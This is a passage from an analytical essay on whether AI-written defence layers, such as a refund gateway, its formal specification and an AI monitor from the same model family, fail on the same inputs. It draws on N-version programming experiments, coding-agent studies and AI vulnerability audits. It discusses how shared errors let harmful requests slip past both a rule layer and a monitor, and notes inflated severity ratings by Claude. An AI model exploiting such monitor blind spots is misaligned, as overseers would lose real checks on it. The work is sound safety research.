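More detailed rules are being developed. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. In the United States, a contractor identified possible gaps concerning AI in 71 nuclear regulatory guides and recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission write general guides on topics such as software development with AI. For safety-related software, however, Nuclear Engineering International reports that the existing guides were found adequate for AI too but might need supplements.

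### The gateway under a diversity review

Suppose that one model family drafted the shop's refund policy, its formal specification and its tests, and that a model from the same family is the monitor. A reviewer using the six kinds of diversity might reach these results:

| Kind of diversity | Gateway compared with monitor | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Fixed rules against a trained model | Most of it |
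| Equipment | The shop's servers against the supplier's | Most of it, if they run separately |
| Function | Enforcing limits against spotting suspicious requests | Some, but both use the same idea of a permitted refund |
| People | The same model family drafted one and is the other | Little, unless the shop's staff wrote the requirement precisely |
| Signals | Both read the same request | None, whoever wrote the gateway |
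| Software | Evaluating rules against running a neural network | Most of it |

At least some diversity survives in four or five of the six rows, but the ten refunds of 199 still get past both layers. The kinds of diversity that survive mainly protect the shop against faults that arise while the systems run, such as a server crash or a bug in the signature library. The misreading of "200 a day" happened before the systems ran and affected both layers.

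The reviewer can expose the problem by treating the interpretation of the manager's sentence as its own block and assuming it fails. No layer is left to compensate, because the policy, specification, tests and monitor all rely on that block. If the reviewer instead assumes a bug in the signature library, the monitor can still catch a strange request, so the shop has some protection.

The table also suggests a repair that doesn't require knowing who wrote anything. The shop could add a check that uses its sales records to make sure no customer gets back more than they paid. Those records are a different signal, and the check doesn't depend on the manager's sentence about daily limits. If the fraudster had bought a single item for 199, the check would stop nine of the ten refunds.

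### What the argument still has to show

The review shows that the layers could share an error, but not how often they do, and a safeguard can be worth having even if it sometimes fails along with another. Safety engineers disagree about how likely shared errors are. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) discussed programs that AI models had written from one specification. He pointed to an older explanation of why human programmers make the same mistakes: they were taught similar things. He suspected that different models may have the same weakness and wanted more research before anyone relied on them for safety.

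Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, was more optimistic. He expected less overlap between models trained mainly on text from different cultures, such as Chinese and American ones, and between programs written in different programming languages. The suggestion about culture is plausible but needs testing. The one about programming languages fits badly with Preckshot's ranking, which puts language last. Neither would help a company that buys its coding agent and its monitor from the same supplier.

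A simple formula shows which quantities matter. Let p1 again be the share of harmful requests that the gateway lets through. Let s be the fraction of those that get through because of an error in the specification, an assumption or the code outside the boundary, and let c be the chance that the monitor misses one of these. For the rest, which get through because of bugs in the code inside the boundary, let the monitor's miss rate be p2. Then

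P(both fail) = p1·[s·c + (1 − s)·p2].

Suppose that p1 and p2 are 0.01 and s is 0.1. Now the shop verifies the gateway, and the proof removes every bug inside the boundary but none of the other errors. The gateway's failure rate p1 falls to 0.001 and s rises to 1. The effect on joint failures depends heavily on c:

| Chance that the monitor shares the error (c) | Both fail, before the proof | Both fail, after the proof |
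|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00109 | 0.00100 |
| 0.1 | 0.00019 | 0.00010 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00001 |

These numbers are invented. If c is 0.01, the monitor does no worse on these errors than on others, and the proof reduces joint failures tenfold. If c is 1, the gateway alone is ten times better, but joint failures fall by only 8%, because the proof removed the errors the monitor was good at catching and left the ones the monitor shares with the gateway.

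The most important quantity to measure is therefore c. Researchers would have to measure it for two models of one family, for models from different suppliers and for pairs of people, because people share errors too. They would also need s, which they could estimate by tracing real failures in verified systems to their causes, and the rate at which harmful requests reach these errors in practice. An average over ordinary traffic would underestimate that rate, because a fraudster who finds one such request will send it again.

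The NRC holds that traditional design analysis can't predict the likelihood of common-cause failures, which helps explain why its reviewers assume the failures happen and look at the consequences. Researchers can more easily measure how often models make the same mistake than how often engineering teams do, because they can give a model the same requirement a thousand times but couldn't hire a thousand teams to build the same protection system.

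## The view that partial independence and cheaper checking are enough

Even if the shop's gateway and monitor share some errors, they may still protect it better than whatever it had before AI. A small shop probably had one programmer, a few tests, no proof and nobody to review the code. A third view starts from this comparison and has three premises:

1. Human authors were never independent either.
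2. A layer doesn't have to be fully independent to add protection.
3. AI makes proofs, extra versions and audits affordable for people who had none.

Its conclusion is that AI improves most defenses on balance, even if the errors that remain are more alike.

### Why people make the same mistakes

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why separately written programs fail together on hard inputs, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on request x. Two programmers who work separately then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all requests gives

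P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every request is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of refund requests come from customers without accounts, that half of all programmers handle every one of these wrongly, and that everyone gets the rest right. Each program fails on 0.5% of requests on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of requests. But on average they both fail on a quarter of the requests from customers without accounts, or 0.25% of all requests, which is a hundred times as often.

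Now suppose that an AI model always gets the same half of the awkward requests wrong. Its average failure rate is the same as the programmers', but two copies fail together on 0.5% of requests, twice as often as two people do. Two people, in turn, fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were truly independent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why supporters of this view object to comparing AI with true independence, which people never had either.

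### Hatton's case for several ordinary versions

In 1997 Les Hatton made the best-known argument that partial independence is worth paying for. A company that needs reliable software can spend its money on one excellent version, or on several ordinary versions and use the majority answer. Hatton accepted that the ordinary versions would share some failures, but argued that their majority answer would still be more reliable than the single excellent version. He also expected this advantage to grow as the required reliability rose.

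The experiments mostly support the basic claim. Littlewood and colleagues report that in one experiment with 27 programs, majority votes among three versions failed, on average, about a tenth as often as single versions. In another, adding a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a company can't assume its three versions will do as well as the average.

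Hatton's claim about higher reliability is weaker. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) tested it in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* by removing the worst of the 27 programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. Voting reduced failures 19-fold with all the programs included, only 7-fold after they removed four, and 92-fold after they removed fifteen.

A second experiment suggested the opposite. Voting reduced failures about 64-fold when single versions failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only about twofold when they failed on 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether better programs will also be more alike. The same uncertainty applies to AI-written programs, even if they contain fewer errors.

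The usual objection to Hatton was cost. In *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, Pike (2009) agreed that extra versions help, but thought that even slightly correlated faults made them a poor use of money. He cited Lui Sha's conclusion that one reliable version is almost always the better choice. AI weakens this objection because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* points out. However, AI-written versions also fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

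However, writing the code is only part of the cost, because somebody also has to write requirements clear enough for every version and build the program that compares their answers. The shop could now afford three policy engines, but all three would be based on the manager's sentence about "200 a day".

### The case that agents should replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) takes the third premise furthest. He argues that AI agents can find defects, enforce style and spread knowledge within a team at lower cost than human reviewers can. He also thinks that human review of AI-written code gives false assurance, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests when real scrutiny would take too long. The review queue grows as agents write code faster.

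Monperrus presents no new experiment. Part of his evidence is that agents can fix most of the known bugs in a standard benchmark, which is a different task from noticing a bug that nobody has reported. His point about human reviewers is stronger. He cites a study at Microsoft that concluded code reviews there rarely caught deep logical errors, so an AI reviewer doesn't have to be very good at catching them to match human reviewers.

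He accepts that if one model family both writes and reviews code, the reviewer may overlook the flaws that family tends to produce. To address this, he proposes using reviewers that specialize in security. For missed defects in general, he suggests requiring several agents, based on different models and prompts, to agree before anyone merges a change. To support using security specialists, he cites results showing that recent models find more vulnerabilities than older tools. These results are evidence that the models miss few flaws on average, but not that their misses have a low correlation with the flaws their own family writes. A reviewer could catch 95% of all flaws and still miss most of those from its own family.

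Monperrus would keep human oversight for some changes, including high-risk changes, changes to regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has received. The last exception doesn't seem to cover the shop's refund limit, because the manager did give the agent a requirement, though an ambiguous one. An agent that misread it would have had no reason to ask for help.

Maintainers of security software have so far made the more modest claim that AI review helps when added to human review. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, uses two AI tools in addition to human reviewers to check proposed changes. The tools regularly find problems that the developers then fix, and he thinks the merged code would be worse without them.

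### What AI audits have found

The best evidence for the third premise is that AI systems have found many real vulnerabilities in software that people had examined for decades. OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities on January 27, 2026. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits all of them to researchers at the security company AISLE, one jointly with an outside researcher. It doesn't mention an AI system, but AISLE attributes all twelve to its automated analyzer. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that three of the bugs dated from 1998 to 2000, and that OpenSSL accepted AISLE's fixes for ten of the 20 vulnerabilities AISLE found across three releases. AISLE sells this service, but OpenSSL's list confirms the January findings and credits AISLE's staff with all or part of five fixes.

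The most serious January flaw was in code that reads a format for encrypted messages. It let an attacker overwrite memory before OpenSSL checked whether the message was authentic. In June, OpenSSL fixed another flaw in its handling of the same format, which could make it accept forged messages, and credited several finders, including one at Anthropic. The affected versions show that this flaw was already present in January, so a second audit was worthwhile even after a very successful first one. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* counts 18 fixes in the June releases and attributes the discovery of the only high-severity flaw to a researcher working with Claude.

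AI has also helped to repair software that checks signatures. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in the cryptographic library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website. Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, found the flaw, and wolfSSL's developers have since fixed it.

The largest set of fixes in one product is in the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the details:

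- Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity.
- Including bugs from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025.
- One bug was 15 years old and another was 20.

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271. AI's main contribution was therefore making it affordable to find vulnerabilities on this scale.

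Mozilla avoided many false alarms by having the model build a test case that triggers each suspected bug. Developers can run the test themselves, so, as with a machine-checked proof, they don't have to trust the model. Mozilla rates many bugs by the symptoms a memory-checking tool reports. This works well for memory errors but would miss the shop's ten refunds of 199, which would not cause a crash.

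Some older, fixed defenses held up well against the models. After human researchers repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering some shared objects, Mozilla froze those objects by default. Its logs show that the models tried the same method many times and the new design stopped them.

### Confirmed findings and finished repairs

A discovery protects users only after somebody confirms it, fixes it and distributes the fix. The available counts fall sharply along the way:

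| Findings | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 1,752 that Claude rated high or critical, checked by May 22 | 1,587 were valid, and 1,094 were high or critical |
| 530 high or critical bugs reported to maintainers by May 22 | Maintainers had patched 75 |
| 5,087 vulnerabilities of all severities disclosed by November 2 | Maintainers had patched 629, as far as Anthropic knew |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's May report and the last from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). All three concern open-source software. Anthropic attributes the low number of patches partly to timing and partly to maintainers' limited capacity, and says some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking the public to trust it while withholding details.

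In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the company's public records in September and counted more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). Among the bugs that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. These figures cover a different set from the share of valid findings in May, so they don't directly contradict it, but they suggest that readers should not take Claude's severity ratings at face value.

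The curl project has had similarly mixed results. Stenberg credits AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. But only one of Mythos's five reported vulnerabilities was real. Of 45 findings in another set, Stenberg (2026) considered 36 to be ordinary bugs and accepted 11% as vulnerabilities. Following the advice in one finding would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Audits that are easy to produce can also burden the people who read them. AISLE recounts that curl closed its paid bug bounty after low-quality AI reports overwhelmed its small team.

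### Error rate against correlation

All these repairs reduce the failure rate of individual layers, but AI help may also raise the correlation ρ between them. Suppose that it reduces the failure rate of both the gateway and the monitor from 0.01 to 0.002, while ρ rises from 0 to 0.1. The joint failure rate was 0.0001, and the two-layer formula now gives

0.002² + 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.998 ≈ 0.0002.

Each layer is five times better, but the two together fail twice as often.

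This example is harsh on the AI-assisted layers because it assumes that the human authors have a correlation of zero, which contradicts the first premise. If the human correlation were even slightly above 0.01, the AI-assisted layers would fail together less often than the human-made ones. The table gives the highest correlation the AI-assisted layers could have without failing together more often than the human-made ones.

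| Correlation between human-made layers | Their joint failure rate | Highest tolerable correlation with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.00060 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.00109 | 0.54 |

When correlation causes most joint failures, their rate is roughly the correlation ρ times the error rate p. A fivefold fall in the error rate can then offset about a fivefold rise in correlation. Supporters of this view therefore need evidence on how correlated human-made defenses were, as well as evidence on AI-made ones.

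The risk also depends on whether AI audits existing layers or writes new ones. A correct repair to one layer can't create a joint failure. It may raise ρ, because a larger fraction of the remaining errors is shared, but the shop is no worse off. Joint failures can double, as in the example, only if AI authors add shared errors that human authors would not have made. The record of AI audits is therefore good evidence for using AI to look for faults in a human-written gateway, but much weaker evidence for letting one model family both write the gateway and serve as the monitor.

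### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of the small proof checker, people who expect dependence to return through its inputs, and those who think partial independence is enough make different predictions on six points.

| Disputed point | A small checker is enough | Dependence returns | Partial independence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Shared coding errors do no harm where a proof covers them | Programs from related models often fail on the same inputs | They share failures, but several versions still beat one on average |
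| Specifications | People can keep them short enough to check | Models repeat the code's misreading, and the proof still passes | Some are wrong, but having one is usually better than having none |
| Review | It adds little where there is a proof | Models miss the errors that their own family makes | AI reviewers catch enough errors to justify their low cost |
| Released software | Failures are rare inside the verification boundary | Failures collect in specifications, assumptions and unverified code | Serious faults become rarer as audits and repairs continue |
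| People and configurations | Proofs can enforce any rule that people state precisely | The same bad advice reaches many organizations and layers | AI advice prevents more mistakes than it spreads |
| The attacker | Even a malicious author can't get bad code past a sound checker and a faithful specification | A model like the author can find and exploit the shared errors | Defenders using similar models find and fix most of them first |

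## Do programs written by different models fail on the same inputs?

Experiments can test two of the predictions about code: that programs from related models often fail on the same inputs, and that several versions still beat one on average. Both tests need many programs for one task, a large set of inputs and a reliable source of correct answers. Researchers first ran such an experiment on a large scale with programs written by students, forty years before anyone repeated it with coding agents.

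### Twenty-seven student programs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write programs from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked up to 100 points against 15 conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results.

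Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their output with that of another, very heavily tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so the researchers rejected independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

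Separating the programmers by 3,000 miles didn't prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault occurred at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding changed the answer in borderline cases. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one point could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The student with the most professional experience of this kind of software shared several faults with other students.

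### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, objected to the experiment, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their main complaints in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. They also had a contrasting result from their own experiment with six flight-control programs at UCLA. They had removed 82 faults before accepting those programs and found only one identical pair of faults.

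The reply's most convincing points are about this rival result. Avizienis and his colleagues had counted identical faults, but a vote can fail whenever most of the programs are wrong on the same input, even if their faults differ. Knight and Leveson had found that apparently unrelated faults, in different parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. They could find no statistical test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also pointed out that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

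Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, so the most useful evidence comes from other researchers. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

The critics were right that students are not professional programmers, although their own experiments had the same weakness. It isn't obvious that professionals would share fewer mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that students might vary more than professionals in both their designs and their errors. AI models could vary even less than professionals, since they learn from much of the same published code and may all settle on the usual solution.

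### How hard inputs weaken a vote

The earlier refund example used a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). In this model, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. In the refund example, θ(x) was 0.5 for 1% of the requests and 0 for the rest.

A low failure rate is not evidence that programs fail independently, because any real variation in θ breaks independence. Programs that rarely fail can still all be likely to fail on the same few inputs.

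The same model predicts what a majority vote will achieve. A vote among three programs fails on an input if at least two of them are wrong, which has probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³.

At θ = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so in the refund example a vote among three programs fails as often as one program alone. If one program in ten gets a hard input wrong, the vote reduces the failure rate on that input from 10% to 2.8%. If six in ten get it wrong, the vote increases the rate from 60% to about 65%.

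Eckhardt and Lee also gave a less extreme example, with invented numbers. About 99% of the inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A vote among five versions then reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas it would reduce them more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. A company that wanted fewer than one failure in a billion would need 17 versions instead of five.

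Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods. Let θA(x) and θB(x) be the chances of failure under methods A and B. Then

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, suppose method A produces errors only on refunds to customers without accounts, and method B only on partial refunds to customers with accounts. Programs from A and B would then never fail on the same request. The theory allows this but doesn't include a way to find two such methods.

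*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case even when the covariance isn't negative, because θA·θB can never be larger than the average of θA² and θB². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This favors mixing AI models when nobody knows which is better. But if A is much better than B, two programs from A may still be safer than one from each.

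### The same specification given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They kept the original specification, the 200 acceptance tests and the one million random inputs. They ran 23 models in five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model to write one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests. Twelve delivered no usable program, five delivered a program that crashed, and four delivered one that gave wrong answers.

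Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicted 115.36. Even this difference understates how alike most of the faulty programs were. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, which increased the number of coincidences that chance alone would produce. Within each language the difference was much larger:

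| Language | Accepted programs | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

The same number appears three times mainly because programs in all three languages made the same mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

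The two circles are the same for an equilateral triangle but can differ greatly for a flat one. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake wrongly returns "no" when checking whether they fit inside a circle of radius 6. An error that affects 419 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests, so most programs that contained it passed.

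Changing the tool or the language reduced the overlap in failures only a little. When both programs in a pair failed, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools. They also did so in 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages, which counts against Jones's suggestion that changing the language would reduce the overlap. Suppliers did differ, though, as none of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed on any input.

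Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak points in the specification. This explanation fits a smaller problem, where the specification left unclear which of two angles a program should compare. It fits the circle error less well, because geometry gives one correct answer for the smallest circle around three points. A clearer specification might have reminded the models of the flat triangle, but they were not choosing between two reasonable readings.

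### What three-way voting achieved

The researchers then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a majority vote. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Ron and colleagues take this as support for Hatton's argument that several versions are worthwhile even if their failures are correlated.

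The threefold improvement depends heavily on the one very poor program, which caused more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the average single program failed on 173 inputs. Voting handles such a program well because the other two programs usually outvote it.

Voting reduced failures from the circle error much less. The published counts closely fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs, including the very poor one, all fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its three programs belong to the 18. That would happen in 5,406 groups and give an average of 130.96 failures across all groups, almost exactly the published figure. On these inputs, then, voting reduced the failure rate only from about 37% to 31%.

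### Students and agents compared

Both experiments used the same specification, so their results allow a rough comparison between human and AI authors. In the table, the pair figures, the correlations and the students' voting figure are calculated from the published counts.

| Result per million inputs | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average joint failures of two programs | 13 | 57 |
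| Average failures of a three-way vote | 37 | 131 |
| Correlation between two random programs | 0.02 | 0.15 |

A typical agent-written program failed about half as often as a typical student program. But two agent-written programs failed together more than four times as often as two student programs did, and votes among three agent-written programs failed more than three times as often as votes among three student programs. The pair figure is closer to the shop's situation, because the shop doesn't use voting and a harmful request has to get past both of its layers.

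The correlation in the last row is the ρ in the two-layer formula. It was about eight times as high for the AI agents as for the human programmers, while the humans' error rate was less than twice the agents'. Supporters of partial independence are right that human programmers were never independent. On this problem, however, the agents' lower error rate did not make up for their higher correlation.

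These ratios shouldn't be applied to software in general, because nearly all of the agents' joint failures came from a single geometry error, the mishandling of flat triangles. Without that error, the models' programs would have looked far better than the students' on every row. The two sets of random inputs may also have contained different proportions of flat triangles. Shape of Code adds that later experiments with people had much lower error rates, so students in the 1980s may be a poor standard for human programmers. The comparison is still a reason not to assume that better individual programs will fail together less often.

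The specification has also been public for decades, so some models may have been trained on it or on published solutions. Because each configuration produced only one program, the experiment can't show how much a model's errors vary between attempts.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Results from many problems are less likely to depend on one error. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models each wrote programs in five languages from three styles of prompt, with five attempts at each combination, for a total of 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 40.8% that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

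The first measure compares the number of failures two programs share with the number expected by chance. If one program fails Fi of T tests and the other fails Fj, the expected number is Fi·Fj/T. The score is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation, so programs that fail independently would score zero on average. For example, two programs that each fail four of 20 edge cases would share 0.8 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.73. If they actually share three, their score is (3 − 0.8)/0.73, or about 3.

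The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. On the edge cases, about 72% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. Programs from the same model had more similar failures than programs from different models. Prompt style made almost no difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions, so a developer can't expect to gain much independence by telling one model to be creative.

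The second measure shows how much of the possible benefit voting delivers. Nogueira and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. From each program's failure rate, calculate the chance that a majority would pass one test if failures were independent.
2. Multiply this chance across all the tests to get the chance that the vote would pass every one.
3. Subtract the average reliability of the individual programs, meaning the share that pass every test. The result is the gain available under independence.
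4. Divide the gain that voting actually produced by this available gain.

Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If independent failures would have raised it to 0.95, the available gain would have been 0.07 and voting would have realized 0.03 of it, or about 43%. The 0.95 is only an illustration, but it gives a result close to the study's overall figures of 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. The share depended mainly on whether the programs came from one model:

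| Programs in the vote | Share of gain, three programs | Share of gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The shares are probably more trustworthy than the reliability levels. Only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests passed every test, which is hard to reconcile with an average reliability of 0.88 unless averaging across problems explains the difference.

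Carefully chosen combinations of models did better than average. Votes that combined GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the available gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable mixed pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had 0.97. Voting is therefore more useful to a company that doesn't know which model is best, since one that does know may do better to use that model alone, as Littlewood and Miller's formula allows.

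The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. To work out which values on a grid were connected, they used quantities such as the grid's size instead of its actual layout. The test results made the programs look more diverse than they were, so the scores could underestimate how often models share a mistake, even though they measure shared failures correctly.

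In another way, the scores probably exaggerate the effect of AI, because both measures assume that an independent program is as likely to fail one test as another. Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs by unrelated people would also share failures if some tests were harder than others. Separating ordinary tests from edge cases only partly solves this problem, and the study has no comparison group of faulty human programs. The results therefore don't show that AI models are less independent than people.

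The study's results do show that a shared model matters. For each of the twelve models, adding programs from other models to a vote helped more than adding more of its own. Hard tests alone can't easily explain this, because both kinds of vote used the same problems. This is the most direct evidence here that a model family tends to repeat its own mistakes. The study left out the largest frontier models, though. The stronger models it included were less similar to the others, but their own programs still tended to fail together.

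### From programs to layers of defense

Both AI studies tested small, self-contained programs, but larger systems also fail where their parts connect. Knight and Leveson noted the same limitation in their own experiment. Contest problems are also unusually precise. Nogueira and colleagues argue that they are therefore a best case for independence, since real requirements are more ambiguous. Their argument is plausible for the shop, whose gateway failed because the phrase "200 a day" was ambiguous. But real projects also have people who ask questions and correct misunderstandings, which neither study included.

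The larger gap is that all the programs in each experiment did the same job, while the shop's gateway and monitor do different ones. Neither study tests whether an AI monitor fails on the same inputs as an AI-written rule-based layer, so it would be wrong to use the correlation of 0.15 in the shop's calculation.

Littlewood and Miller's formula suggests that the answer depends on the kind of fault. A bug in the signature library lets through malformed signatures, which may look unusual to the monitor. If so, the inputs that are hard for the gateway are easy for the monitor, and the covariance could even be negative. But the ten refunds of 199 are hard for both. An average over all requests would hide this difference.

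Researchers could directly measure c, the chance that a monitor shares the gateway's error. They could ask a model to write refund policies from several hundred ordinary instructions and collect the harmful requests that those policies wrongly allow. They would then show these requests to monitors from the same model family, monitors from other families and human reviewers. The fraction that each monitor misses is its value of c. Repeating the test with policies that people wrote would show how much of c comes from the shared model and how much from requests that are hard to recognize as harmful. Even if models give the same wrong answers on general benchmarks, that would be only indirect evidence about c.

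With only 400 wrongly allowed requests, such an experiment would usually estimate c to within five percentage points of its true value. Proving that a whole system almost never fails is much harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. US aviation regulators, for example, accept about one failure in a billion hours for the most critical systems, or one in roughly 114,000 years. Researchers can estimate c much sooner because they start with requests that have already passed the gateway, so they don't have to wait for rare failures.

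## Do AI-written specifications repeat the errors of the code?

In the voting experiments, researchers had a trusted answer for every input, but a proof checker can only compare the code with its specification. It can't detect an error that the two share. Several studies from 2026 measure how often AI models write specifications that share the code's errors.

### Faithful, weak and misled specifications

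A weak specification accepts every correct program but also many incorrect ones. For example, a sorting specification that requires only increasing order accepts a program that always returns an empty list.

A specification can also be wrong because it repeats an error in the code. Suppose a faulty program sorts a list but drops repeated items, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. A model that reads this program may assume the behavior is intended and write a specification requiring the output to be strictly increasing and contain each distinct item once. The faulty program then passes, and a correct sorting program fails.

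| Specification | Correct sorting program | Program that drops repeats | Program that returns an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: in order, with exactly the same items | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Weak: in order | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Misled: strictly increasing, each distinct item once | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Faulty code should fail against a faithful specification, so a failed proof can be the right result (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*).

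### Soundness and completeness

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into soundness and completeness. R_I is the set of input-output pairs that the plain-language requirement allows, and R_F is the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is sound if it allows nothing the requirement forbids (R_F ⊆ R_I), and complete if it allows everything the requirement allows (R_I ⊆ R_F). Soundness in this sense is separate from the soundness of a proof checker. The weak sorting specification is complete but unsound, and the misled one is neither sound nor complete.

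Their example is a binary search. The program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the leftmost position of that number, counting from zero, or −1 if the list doesn't contain it. The specification has a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs. Each can be too strict or too loose:

| Error | Example | Test that exposes it |
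|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Every number must be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| Precondition too loose | It checks only the list's length | It accepts the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] |
| Postcondition too strict | The answer must be a position in the list | It rejects −1 in a search for 24 |
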